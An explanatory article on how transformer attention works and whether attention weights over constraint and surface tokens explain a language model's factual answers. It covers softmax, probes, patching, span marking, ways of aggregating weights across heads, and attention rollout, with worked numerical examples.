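# Attention to constraint tokens and surface tokens in transformers, and whether attention explains factual outputs

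## How attention works inside a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. It produces text one piece at a time. Before each new piece, it computes attention weights, which are numbers that determine how much each earlier piece of text feeds into the next step of the computation. Researchers can extract these weights and display them over the text, which makes it tempting to use them to explain what a model did. The dispute here is whether they explain factual answers. Some words in a question determine the right answer, while others merely stand out or hold the sentence together. The split of attention between these two groups might account for whether the model gets the fact right. That idea combines three claims: that attention predicts which answers are correct, that it reveals what the model used to reach them, and that changing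 the attention would change the answers. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, thousands of questions. One prompt asks for the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in and begins the reply with "The player was born in". The model should continue with 1963. To do so, it must use "Michael Jordan", which identifies the person, and "year" and "born", which identify the fact about him. "Basketball player" also helps, since other people share the name. Removing "Tell me" from the prompt would not change the right answer. The model has to make its prediction at the final "in", which on its own fits thousands of continuations.

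### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Different models split the same text differently. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A person's name often takes several tokens.

The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention part, and a small network that goes by the name of MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward layer. Each part computes a new vector for every position in the text and adds it to the vector already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the state of position i after layer ℓ is

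x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP layer adds. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes into it stays available to later layers unless one of them actively deletes it. The vector at one particular layer and position is an example of an activation, the general word for an internal value that the model computes while it runs.

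After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns those scores into probabilities. It selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again. If "1963" is split into several tokens, the model needs several runs to produce it, each with its own attention weights.

### Queries, keys and values

The MLP layer processes each position separately, so at the final "in" it cannot by itself bring in anything about Jordan. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this limit with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn only which token tends to follow the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given a prompt that ends in "in", it would make the same prediction for every player in the dataset. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another.

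The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, and with them it computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that receives information. The keys and values belong to the positions that may supply it. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives one score per position, and the scores determine the weights. The values are the content that the head passes on, each multiplied by its weight. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the whole operation in one line:

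Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and d is the number of components in a query or key. The original model had eight heads per layer, with d = 64. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large as d increases. If the components of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, so the typical size of the scores would grow with d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where it passes back almost no training signal.

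In a model that generates text from left to right, the head sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before applying the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. Each position can therefore draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Each head then multiplies its weighted sum of values by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine which tokens a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information it takes and how it writes that into the new position. The attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, so a token with a large weight can still have a small effect.

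### One softmax by hand

The softmax turns scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose one head, at the final "in", can attend to only four tokens, with the invented scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, already divided by √d.

| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight | Weight if "born" also scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
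| Jordan | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| born | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| year | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| the | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 11.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If one token's score is one point higher than another's, its weight is 2.72 times as large. Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

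The last column shows that a token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. "Jordan" has the same score in both cases, but its weight drops from 0.64 to 0.46 because the weights must sum to 1 and "born" has taken a larger share. When a head gives a name less weight on one question than on another, the name may have matched the query less well, or another token may have matched it better, and the weight alone doesn't show which happened. An ordinary head's weights sum to 1 even if nothing in the text fits its query.

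Some recent models relax that last rule. In GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, each head has one extra learned score that belongs to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the head includes this score in the softmax, then discards its portion without rescaling the rest. With an extra score of 2 in the example above, the weight on "Jordan" would be 0.39, and the weights on all four real tokens would sum to 0.61.

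### How many weights stand behind one answer

The worked example had one head and four tokens. The smallest Llama-2 model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. The next has 40 layers of 40 heads, or 1,600, and the largest has 80 layers of 64, or 5,120. If the prompt is 20 tokens long, predicting the next token involves 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 weights at the final position in the smallest model and 102,400 in the largest. The earlier positions also have their own weights, which determine what information the final position can get from those positions.

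"The model's attention to Jordan" is therefore a summary that someone has to calculate from thousands of numbers, not a quantity that the model computes. Different rules for calculating it, such as taking the average or the maximum, may give different answers. The sum of all the weights is uninformative because the weights in each of the 1,024 heads sum to 1, so the total is always 1,024.

In the first layer, the vector at "Jordan" represents little more than that token. Twenty layers later, it also contains what earlier heads brought over from "Michael" and "basketball", and what the MLP layers added. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues' summary of earlier research on how models recall facts, the MLP layers at the tokens of "LeBron James" bring out the information that he plays basketball, and attention then carries it to the last token, where it is used for the prediction. On this account,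 a late head that attends to "James" is collecting a fact that the MLP layers have already retrieved. Attention weight on a position in a late layer therefore applies to everything that has accumulated there, which may include very little of the original word.

Several current models depart from the standard design described above. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-Next uses full attention in only every fourth layer, a design the Qwen3.5 family later adopted. Most of the other layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, a form of linear attention that compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size. These layers also move information between tokens, but *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) notes that they do not normalise their weights to sum to 1. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in such hybrids the linear layers help to build the query and the full-attention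 (softmax) layers do the lookup. A hybrid's softmax weights can therefore show which tokens the model attended to in a lookup while leaving out much of how it formed the query.

### Probes, AUROC, ablation and patching

Research on attention and factual answers repeatedly uses four tools. The first two measure how well values inside the model correlate with correct answers. The other two change something inside the model and record what happens.

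A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal values, such as whether the answer is going to be right. A linear probe multiplies each internal value by a learned coefficient and converts the sum into a probability. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built theirs on attention weights with one coefficient per head, or 1,024 coefficients for the smallest Llama-2. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation between the internal values and the property, but gives no evidence that the model uses that information. The probe may also have learned the task on its own, so some researchers run a control with randomised labels.

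AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a probe or other detector performs. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector of correct answers gives two right answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2. It scores the right answer higher in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is convenient because it needs no cut-off between "right" and "wrong", but *Metrics reloaded* (2022) warns that it can mislead when one class is rare. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a detector that catches 90% of the errors and falsely flags 10% of the correct answers looks strong, but only about one in twelve of the answers it flags is wrong.

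Ablation means removing a component's output and checking whether the model's behaviour breaks. Researchers replace the output with zeros or, a little better, with its average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two weaknesses. First, ablation removes everything a component carries, so it can't show whether the component matters because it carries the fact or because it carries the language of the prompt. Second, models contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so less than a third was visible. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head was unimportant.

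Activation patching is more selective. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second to confirm that it predicts "Rome". The experimenter then runs the second prompt again with one activation copied from the first. If the prediction moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching a component that handles only those shared features does not move the prediction.

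The direction of patching affects the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patching an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from patching a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each do the job alone, corrupting either one changes nothing, so a test of necessity won't identify either head. A test of sufficiency has the same problem when the model needs both heads together, because restoring only one changes nothing.

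Experimenters usually patch one component at a time, which can miss cases where one component's effect depends on the state of another. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examined this problem in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components at once. This limitation may not always matter in practice. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, changing an upstream head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

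## Constraint tokens and surface tokens

To measure attention to the tokens that fix an answer, someone first has to decide which tokens those are. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their rule from the constraint satisfaction problem, a standard idea in computer science in which a solution is anything that meets every condition on a list. They define a factual query as a set of K pairs:

{(C₁, V₁), …, (C_K, V_K)}

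Each C is a span of tokens that names a constraining entity, such as a person or a date. Each V is a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the model's answer meets that constraint and 0 otherwise. An answer is a factual error if any verifier returns 0.

One of their prompts is "Tell me the performer of the song Bad Romance", with a reply that begins "The performer is". Here K is 1, the span is "Bad Romance", and the verifier checks whether the reply continues with "Lady Gaga". The word "performer" is outside the span, although replacing it with "producer" would change the right answer. The definition puts that part of the question into the verifier. This matters little within the song dataset, where the prompts differ only in the song title, but it means the marked span doesn't include every token that determines the answer.

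A second prompt asks for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939. It has two spans, the name and the dates, each with its own verifier.

| Answer | Author verifier | Date verifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Sun Also Rises* (1926) | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) | 1 | 0 | Error |
| *The Great Gatsby* (1925) | 0 | 1 | Error |
| A title that does not exist | 0 | 0 | Error |

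The two middle answers are wrong for different reasons, which a single right-or-wrong label would not show. The definition requires an answer to meet all the constraints, so a query that joins its conditions with "or" would need a different rule.

Earlier research on how models recall facts mostly used triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Bad Romance, performed by, Lady Gaga). A triple has one constraint, with the subject as its span and the relation and object defining its verifier.

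Written instructions also fit the definition. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) lists 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. One tells the model to use no commas. The instruction is the span, and the verifier searches the response for a comma. Under the definition, a true answer that contains a comma is a "factual error", while a false answer without commas passes. For instructions, a verdict of 1 therefore means only that the model complied, not that its answer is true.

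Some instructions can't be verified from the answer alone. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of "read each file individually". A model that skipped half the files could produce the same text as one that read them all.

Verifiers also produce errors. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A response that puts the sentence in bold fails a plain text match because of the extra asterisks. They added a looser check that removes common formatting and opening or closing lines before testing again. This check can wrongly pass an answer that exceeds a word limit, because removing the first line shortens it. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions by the strict check and 85.37% by the loose one. For the song prompt, Yuksekgonul and colleagues require the reply to begin with exactly the expected tokens, so "Stefani Germanotta, known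 as Lady Gaga" would count as an error. For the book prompt, they look the title up in the database WikiData and ask GPT-3.5 whether the author and date match. Verifier errors therefore affect any claim that attention correlates with correctness.

### Three kinds of surface token

"Surface token" is a looser label than "constraint token", with no verifier and no agreed formal definition. It covers three kinds of text that researchers have mostly studied under other names.

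One kind of surface token is a salient cue that points to the wrong answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses "salience bias" for cases where conspicuous but irrelevant details draw a model away from what the task requires. In the question behind the title, "50 meters" suggests walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Each item in the paper's benchmark lists its distracting numbers, which are the surface tokens, separately from the condition that the answer must respect.

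Another kind is a false claim that the question repeats. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. A false X appears twice and may prompt the model to correct it, although the question asks only what the user believes.

Surface tokens are function words, punctuation and formatting. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) defines function tokens as a fixed list of three articles, ten prepositions and six punctuation marks. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) classifies tokens by part of speech, counting determiners and prepositions as function words and punctuation as a separate class. "This" and "during" are function words under the second definition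 but not the first.

The three kinds need different comparisons. "50 meters" supports a rival answer, and a false claim can lead the model to answer a different question. A comma usually does neither, so if a head gives more weight to commas on the questions a model gets wrong, that is not evidence that a misleading cue distracted the model.

A difference in attention between constraint spans and function words could partly reflect grammar, because constraint spans are often names and dates, while function words are articles and prepositions. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) used a profile shared by many models to study how much attention each word receives in ordinary English prose, and found that a word's grammatical role predicted this better than its surface form. Surface form here means length, punctuation, capitalisation and closeness to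 a sentence edge. Comparing attention to the same span on right and wrong answers avoids much of the effect of grammar.

Function words can also determine the answer. "A flight from Paris to Rome" and "a flight to Paris from Rome" differ only in the placement of two prepositions, both on Dangal and Shakya's list. Models seem to vary in how much they depend on such words. Dangal and Shakya replaced all the prepositions in a stretch of text with line breaks and measured the effect on a later word's probability. In OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, this did more damage than replacing the same number of content tokens at 16 of 21 distances. In GPT-2 it did more damage at 7 of 20 distances, and in LLaMA-3.2-1B at none. These differences are only rough, because the size of the damage varied by up to a factor of two between identical runs and line breaks themselves carry structural meaning.

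### Names, changing roles and hidden constraints

When a name spans several tokens, the whole name identifies the subject, but the tokens do not contribute equally. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier evidence that models gather facts about "The Space Needle" at its last token, "le". At "Space" the model cannot yet add information about Seattle, because the next word might be "Jam".

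In their own experiment, Feucht and colleagues used linear probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from the vector at each position. They tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b had answered correctly. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of the subject, but not at other types of token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name. That information may instead persist in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

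The facts tend to gather at the last token, but Feucht and colleagues note that this is not always so. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have recognised the Eiffel Tower. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found a clear exception in the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., where "Jr." received very little attention and "Oubre" the most. They therefore mark the whole name, rather than only its last token, and take the largest value within it.

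Information about a constraint can also spread beyond the span, because later tokens attend to the name. Dangal and Shakya conclude that where function tokens matter, it is because of the context accumulated in their hidden states. Attention from a final token to a comma may therefore carry information about the name before it, although a count by label would record it as attention to a surface token.

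Whether a token counts as a constraint token or a surface token can also depend on the question. In the car wash example, the distance is a distraction. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of distance in questions about going to a coffee shop, where it properly decides between walking and driving. A useful test is to change the token and see whether the right answer changes. This test doesn't show whether the model's own answer depends on the token.

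In Nguyen and Salim's prompts, a claim changes role in the same way. When "I believe that X" is followed by "Is it true that X?", the answer depends on the content of X. When it is followed by "Do I believe that X?", the truth of X is irrelevant, but the claim is still not wholly a surface token. Answering properly requires noticing that the second X matches the first, since "I believe that X. Do I believe that Y?" might have a different answer. We therefore cannot tell from an attention weight on the claim's tokens whether the model is using the claim's identity or its truth.

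The label also depends on the verifier. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, added instructions about matters such as length and style to mathematics problems, then scored only whether the model solved them. The added words are constraint tokens if the verifier checks whether the response obeys the instructions, but they are closer to distractions if it checks only the mathematics, because the correct solution is the same without them. "Attention to constraints" therefore means something different there from attention to a player's name in a question about the player.

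Hidden constraints fit the definition worst, because it pairs each verifier with a span and no token in the car wash question states that the car must be there. One option is to mark the words that imply the condition, such as "wash my car". Li, Zhang and colleagues provide a way to check such a choice, which is to replace a word and see whether the answer changes. In one of their scenarios, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the better action, since a couch is too heavy to carry. "Couch" therefore passes the test, even though it states no condition.

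They also wrote versions that state the condition outright, with a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", which provides a span to mark. To control for the effect of extra words, they wrote other versions with an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's light gray cover. A model may also state the condition itself. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the model state its task before it answers. Once the model has written "Get your car to the car wash", later tokens can attend to that text.

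Models may also process stated and unstated conditions through different mechanisms. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared prompts that state a time limit, such as "8 months", with prompts that leave the model to infer a preference from the options. Stated limits had strong effects across many layers, including MLP layers. Without a stated limit, the preference depended mainly on a smaller set of attention heads around layers 21 and 22. This result comes from one model, but it is a reason not to treat words that imply a condition as equivalent to words that state it.

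### How researchers mark the spans

The most reliable way to mark a span is to build the prompt from a template. Yuksekgonul and colleagues insert a song title or a player's name into a fixed sentence, so they know where it begins and ends. Nguyen and Salim use their template to mark both copies of the claim. Qi and colleagues append their instructions to the original problem, which also fixes the boundary. But real users do not write from templates, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that finding the span in an arbitrary query may be difficult. They assume the span is known.

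Hand labelling covers more varied text. Li, Zhang and colleagues had five people judge each version of their paired scenarios, while two auditors checked that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 100 passed. These checks establish that an edit matters, but a researcher measuring attention still has to decide how many of the surrounding words belong to the constraint.

The third method uses another model to find the constraint tokens. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to extract the text that expresses each constraint, then matched that text to token positions. This works on prompts with no fixed form, but the extractor can miss a condition or include too much text. Matching is also harder when a phrase occurs twice or when two spellings are split into different tokens. According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama-2-7b splits "Hawaii"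 into two tokens when it is capitalized and four when it is not.

Suppose a true span has four tokens, and one head gives them weights of 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The effect of marking the span incorrectly depends on how the researcher summarises these weights.

| Marking | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct span | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Six extra tokens, each with weight 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.009 | 0.050 |
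| Largest token missing | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Marking extra words as constraint tokens barely changes the sum but cuts the mean by more than half, even though the model's attention is the same. Li, Yu and colleagues use the mean. Qi and colleagues' score is also sensitive to span size. For each head, they take the smallest set of tokens that receives half the attention, calculate the fraction of that set made up of constraint tokens, and divide it by the constraint tokens' share of the whole context. If constraint tokens make up 20% of the set and 10% of the context, the score is 2. If another 5% of the context is marked by mistake, and none of those tokens are in the set, the score falls to 1.33.

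Errors in marking constraint tokens usually make a real difference in attention harder to detect if they are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly. Errors that vary with correctness are more serious because they can create a difference where none exists. For example, an extractor may do worst on long, complicated prompts, which the model is also likely to get wrong. Measured attention to the constraints would then be lower for wrong answers even if the model had attended to them normally. Checking the extractor against a hand-marked sample, separately for right and wrong answers, would reveal this problem.

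Span length can affect the results even when the tokens are marked perfectly. A longer span can receive more total attention because it has more tokens, and longer claims may also be harder to judge. Nguyen and Salim sum the attention weights on the claim, so they included its token count in a regression when they compared right and wrong answers.

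## Combining attention weights across heads, layers and tokens

Suppose a layer has four heads, and the prompt contains one constraint token and one surface token. At the final position, the heads give the two tokens these invented weights:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint token | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.165 | 0.60 |
| Surface token | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

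The model attends more to the surface token if we take the mean across heads, but three times as much to the constraint token if we take the maximum. Both calculations are correct. Head 1 would have to give the constraint token a weight above 0.74 for that token to have the higher mean. The better rule depends on whether the answer relies on head 1 alone or on all four heads, and we can't tell that from the weights.

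Researchers have to choose how to combine attention weights across tokens, heads, layers and, when the answer is long, generated tokens. In the formulas below, A(ℓ, h, t, j) is the weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to token j when the model produces token t. The model has L layers with H heads each, and the marked span C has |C| tokens. The formulas omit t when only one prediction matters.

### From tokens to a span

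The simplest rule adds up the weights on the span within one head:

share(ℓ, h) = Σ A(ℓ, h, j), over all tokens j in C

A span's attention share is the fraction of the head's attention that goes to it. The mean divides this share by |C|, the number of tokens in the span, and the maximum is the largest single weight. For example, if a 2-token name and a 12-token instruction each have one token with a weight of 0.30 and every other token has a weight of 0.01, the maximum is 0.30 for both. The instruction has the larger share (0.41 versus 0.31), but the name has the larger mean (0.155 versus about 0.034).

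| Span | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (2 tokens) | 0.31 | 0.155 | 0.30 |
| Instruction (12 tokens) | 0.41 | 0.034 | 0.30 |

The sum favours long spans, even when a head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. The mean corrects for this, but it gives a long span a low score when only one or two of its tokens receive most of the attention. It works best when the spans are similar in length or when every word in them matters. Taking the maximum assumes that one token can represent the whole span, which is reasonable for names, since information about a name tends to be concentrated in a single token. The maximum still favours long spans slightly, because more tokens give more chances of a high value.

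Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use a compromise between the mean and the maximum. They want to find which passages in a long context led a model to its response. They average each token's weight over all heads, layers and response tokens, then score a passage by its K highest tokens:

score = (sum of the K largest token averages in C) / min(K, |C|)

With K = 1 this is the maximum, and with K equal to the length of the passage it is the mean. Wang and colleagues found that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, so averaging over all the passage's tokens dilutes the score of an important passage. The choice of K also affects how spans compare. In the table above, both spans score 0.155 with K = 2, but with K = 5 the name scores 0.155 and the instruction scores 0.068.

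They also found that when several passages could each produce the same response, attention divides among them and each scores lower. To reduce this effect, they rescore the passages in many random subsets of the context and average the results. The same problem could arise when a prompt states a constraint twice, because each copy might receive little weight even if the model attends heavily to the constraint overall.

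The order of the steps matters when a rule uses both maxima and means. Suppose one head gives "Michael" a weight of 0.40 and "Jordan" 0, while another gives "Michael" 0 and "Jordan" 0.40. Taking the maximum over the two tokens in each head and then averaging over the heads gives 0.40. Averaging over the heads first and then taking the maximum gives 0.20. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the maximum in each head first, which keeps a name's score high even when different heads attend to different parts of it.

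### Averaging over heads, layers and generated tokens

Li, Yu and colleagues use only means. For each layer and each generated token, they average over the heads and the constraint tokens:

α(ℓ, t) = (1/|C|) Σ (1/H) Σ A(ℓ, h, t, j), over all heads h and all tokens j in C

They then average α over the L layers to get a curve of attention to the constraints as the response grows. They also average α over the tokens of the final answer, which gives one value per layer.

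This rule treats every head as equally informative. It suits a broad question, such as whether attention to the constraints rises or falls overall. However, the figure also falls whenever the text gets longer, because each head's weights sum to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gives each of them 0.01, but after the model has written 400 tokens of reasoning, the same head gives each token 0.002. Li, Yu and colleagues compare answers written with and without prior reasoning, so part of any difference between the two could come from the extra text alone.

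Averaging can also hide a few heads that have most of the effect on the model's answer. The smallest Llama-2 model has 1,024 heads. If ten of them have an attention weight of 0.60 on a constraint token and the rest have 0.02, the mean is 0.026. If the weight in those ten heads then dropped to 0.02, the mean would fall only to 0.020. A rise of 0.006 in each of the other heads would cancel out that fall in the mean, even if the answer depended on the ten.

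Studies that use a model's attention to re-rank documents by relevance to a query suggest that a few selected heads can work better than all of them combined. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), well-chosen sets of 16 heads found relevant text better than random heads or all the heads together. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked within the top ten heads, then declined as more were added.

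Choosing which heads to keep is harder. The contrastive method's eight best heads in Llama-3.1-8B included none of the top eight from a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) adds that the useful heads can differ between queries. These results concern finding text in the prompt. Recalling a player's birth year, which the prompt doesn't contain, may involve different heads or more of them.

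Taking the maximum over all heads avoids dilution, but it can give too much importance to one irrelevant head. If each of 1,024 heads independently had a 1% chance of giving a certain comma more than half its attention, the chance that at least one did so would be 99.997%. Real heads are not independent, but the example shows why a high maximum means less in a large model than in a layer of four heads. The maximum is useful for testing whether any head singles out the token, but not for testing whether the model as a whole does.

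### Learning a coefficient for each head

Instead of choosing the heads in advance, a probe can learn how much each one should count. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' SAT Probe estimates the probability that an answer meets a constraint:

P = σ(b + Σ w(ℓ, h) × m(ℓ, h)), over all layers ℓ and heads h

Here m(ℓ, h) is the head's largest weight on the constraint span, w(ℓ, h) is its coefficient, b is a learned constant and σ turns the total into a probability. A head's coefficient can be negative, in which case more attention from that head lowers the estimate.

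In the four-head example, a coefficient of 1 for head 1 and 0 for the others would score the constraint token 0.60 and the surface token 0.20. A coefficient of 0 for head 1 and 1 for the others would score them 0.06 and 0.60. The training data therefore determine which token scores higher. For a query with several constraints, Yuksekgonul and colleagues multiply the estimated probabilities of meeting each one, so 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.56. The product is exact only if, given the attention weights, meeting one constraint makes meeting the other no more or less likely.

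The probe assumes that each head's effect on the estimate is linear and that the same coefficients suit every question. It also needs enough data to fit those coefficients. The smallest dataset in the study has 756 prompts, fewer than the 1,024 coefficients for the smallest model, so the probe's accuracy on its training prompts would mean little. The researchers test it on held-out prompts.

SAT Probe is trained on labels that mark whether each answer met the constraint, so it is suited to predicting which answers are wrong. A head may get a large coefficient merely because it responds to famous names, about which the model is usually right. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), also learns one coefficient per head. It removes random sets of tokens from the context, measures how this affects the model's response, and fits the coefficients to those effects, so it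 is suited to identifying which tokens influenced the response. The paper finds that AT2 works well even where a plain average over layers and heads is quite inaccurate. Wang and colleagues got weaker results from AT2 in their own tests and suggest that the important heads may depend on the task.

### Counting the most-attended tokens

Qi and colleagues count tokens instead of averaging their weights. For one head at one step, their ratio is

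r = (|T ∩ C| / |T|) / (|C| / N)

where T is the smallest set of tokens that receives at least half of the head's attention, |T ∩ C| is the number of constraint tokens in it and N is the number of tokens in the context. Qi and colleagues average this score over all heads in the last four layers, which assumes that attention in earlier layers can be ignored.

To apply this rule to the four-head example, suppose the context has 20 tokens and the 18 tokens other than the constraint and surface tokens share the remaining attention equally. In head 1, the constraint token alone receives more than half the attention, so its score is 1 / 0.05 = 20. It falls outside T in the other three heads and scores 0 there, so its average is 5. The surface token scores 0 in head 1. In each of the other three heads, it is one of eight tokens in T and scores 2.5, so its average is about 1.9. The ratio gives a higher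 score to the constraint token, as the maximum does, even though its last step is a mean over heads.

The ratio suits comparisons between constraints that take up different shares of their prompts, but it counts every token in T equally, whether the token's weight is 0.40 or 0.02. If the first token is an attention sink, which receives much attention but adds little to the output, it may take more than half of a head's attention. T then contains only that token, and the score is 0 however the head divides the rest.

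The ratio and the mean can also move in opposite directions during a single response. Suppose a prompt has 40 constraint tokens, and the context grows from 200 to 400 tokens.

| | At 200 tokens | At 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight on the constraint tokens | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mean weight per constraint token | 0.0050 | 0.0038 |
| Constraint tokens as a fraction of T | 20% | 15% |
| Constraint tokens as a fraction of the context | 20% | 10% |
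| Ratio | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The mean falls by a quarter while the ratio rises by half. Two studies may therefore be describing the same behaviour even if one reports falling attention to constraints and the other reports rising attention.

### Attention rollout

The rules above credit the weight on a position to the word there, although in later layers the vector also holds information from earlier words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. In each layer, they average the attention matrices over the heads and mix the result equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the part of each vector that the residual stream carries forward unchanged:

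Â(ℓ) = 0.5 A(ℓ) + 0.5 I

Then they multiply the matrices together:

R = Â(L) × Â(L−1) × … × Â(1)

Each row of R shows how one final position divides its attention among the input tokens. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the matrix product as a sum over paths from the final position back to an input token, where each path contributes its weights multiplied together.

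Consider a two-layer model and three tokens, "Jordan", "born" and "in". After the mixing step, suppose "in" gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 in layer 2. In layer 1, "Jordan" gives itself 1, "born" gives "Jordan" 0.40, and "in" gives "Jordan" 0.05. The three paths from the final "in" to the input "Jordan" are:

| Path | Product |
|---|---|
| in → Jordan → Jordan | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| in → born → Jordan | 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14 |
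| in → in → Jordan | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Total | 0.22 |

Most of the total comes through "born", which had attended to "Jordan". The final position's weights on "Jordan" would not show this route.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout had almost no advantage in a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences. For that model, they compared the scores with gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each token, and no method's average correlation exceeded 0.14.

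They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the route through "born" contributes its smallest weight, 0.35, instead of the product of its weights, 0.14. In the small model, flow matched the effects of replacing words at least as well as rollout did in most layers. Flow is much slower to compute, and its values don't sum to 1.

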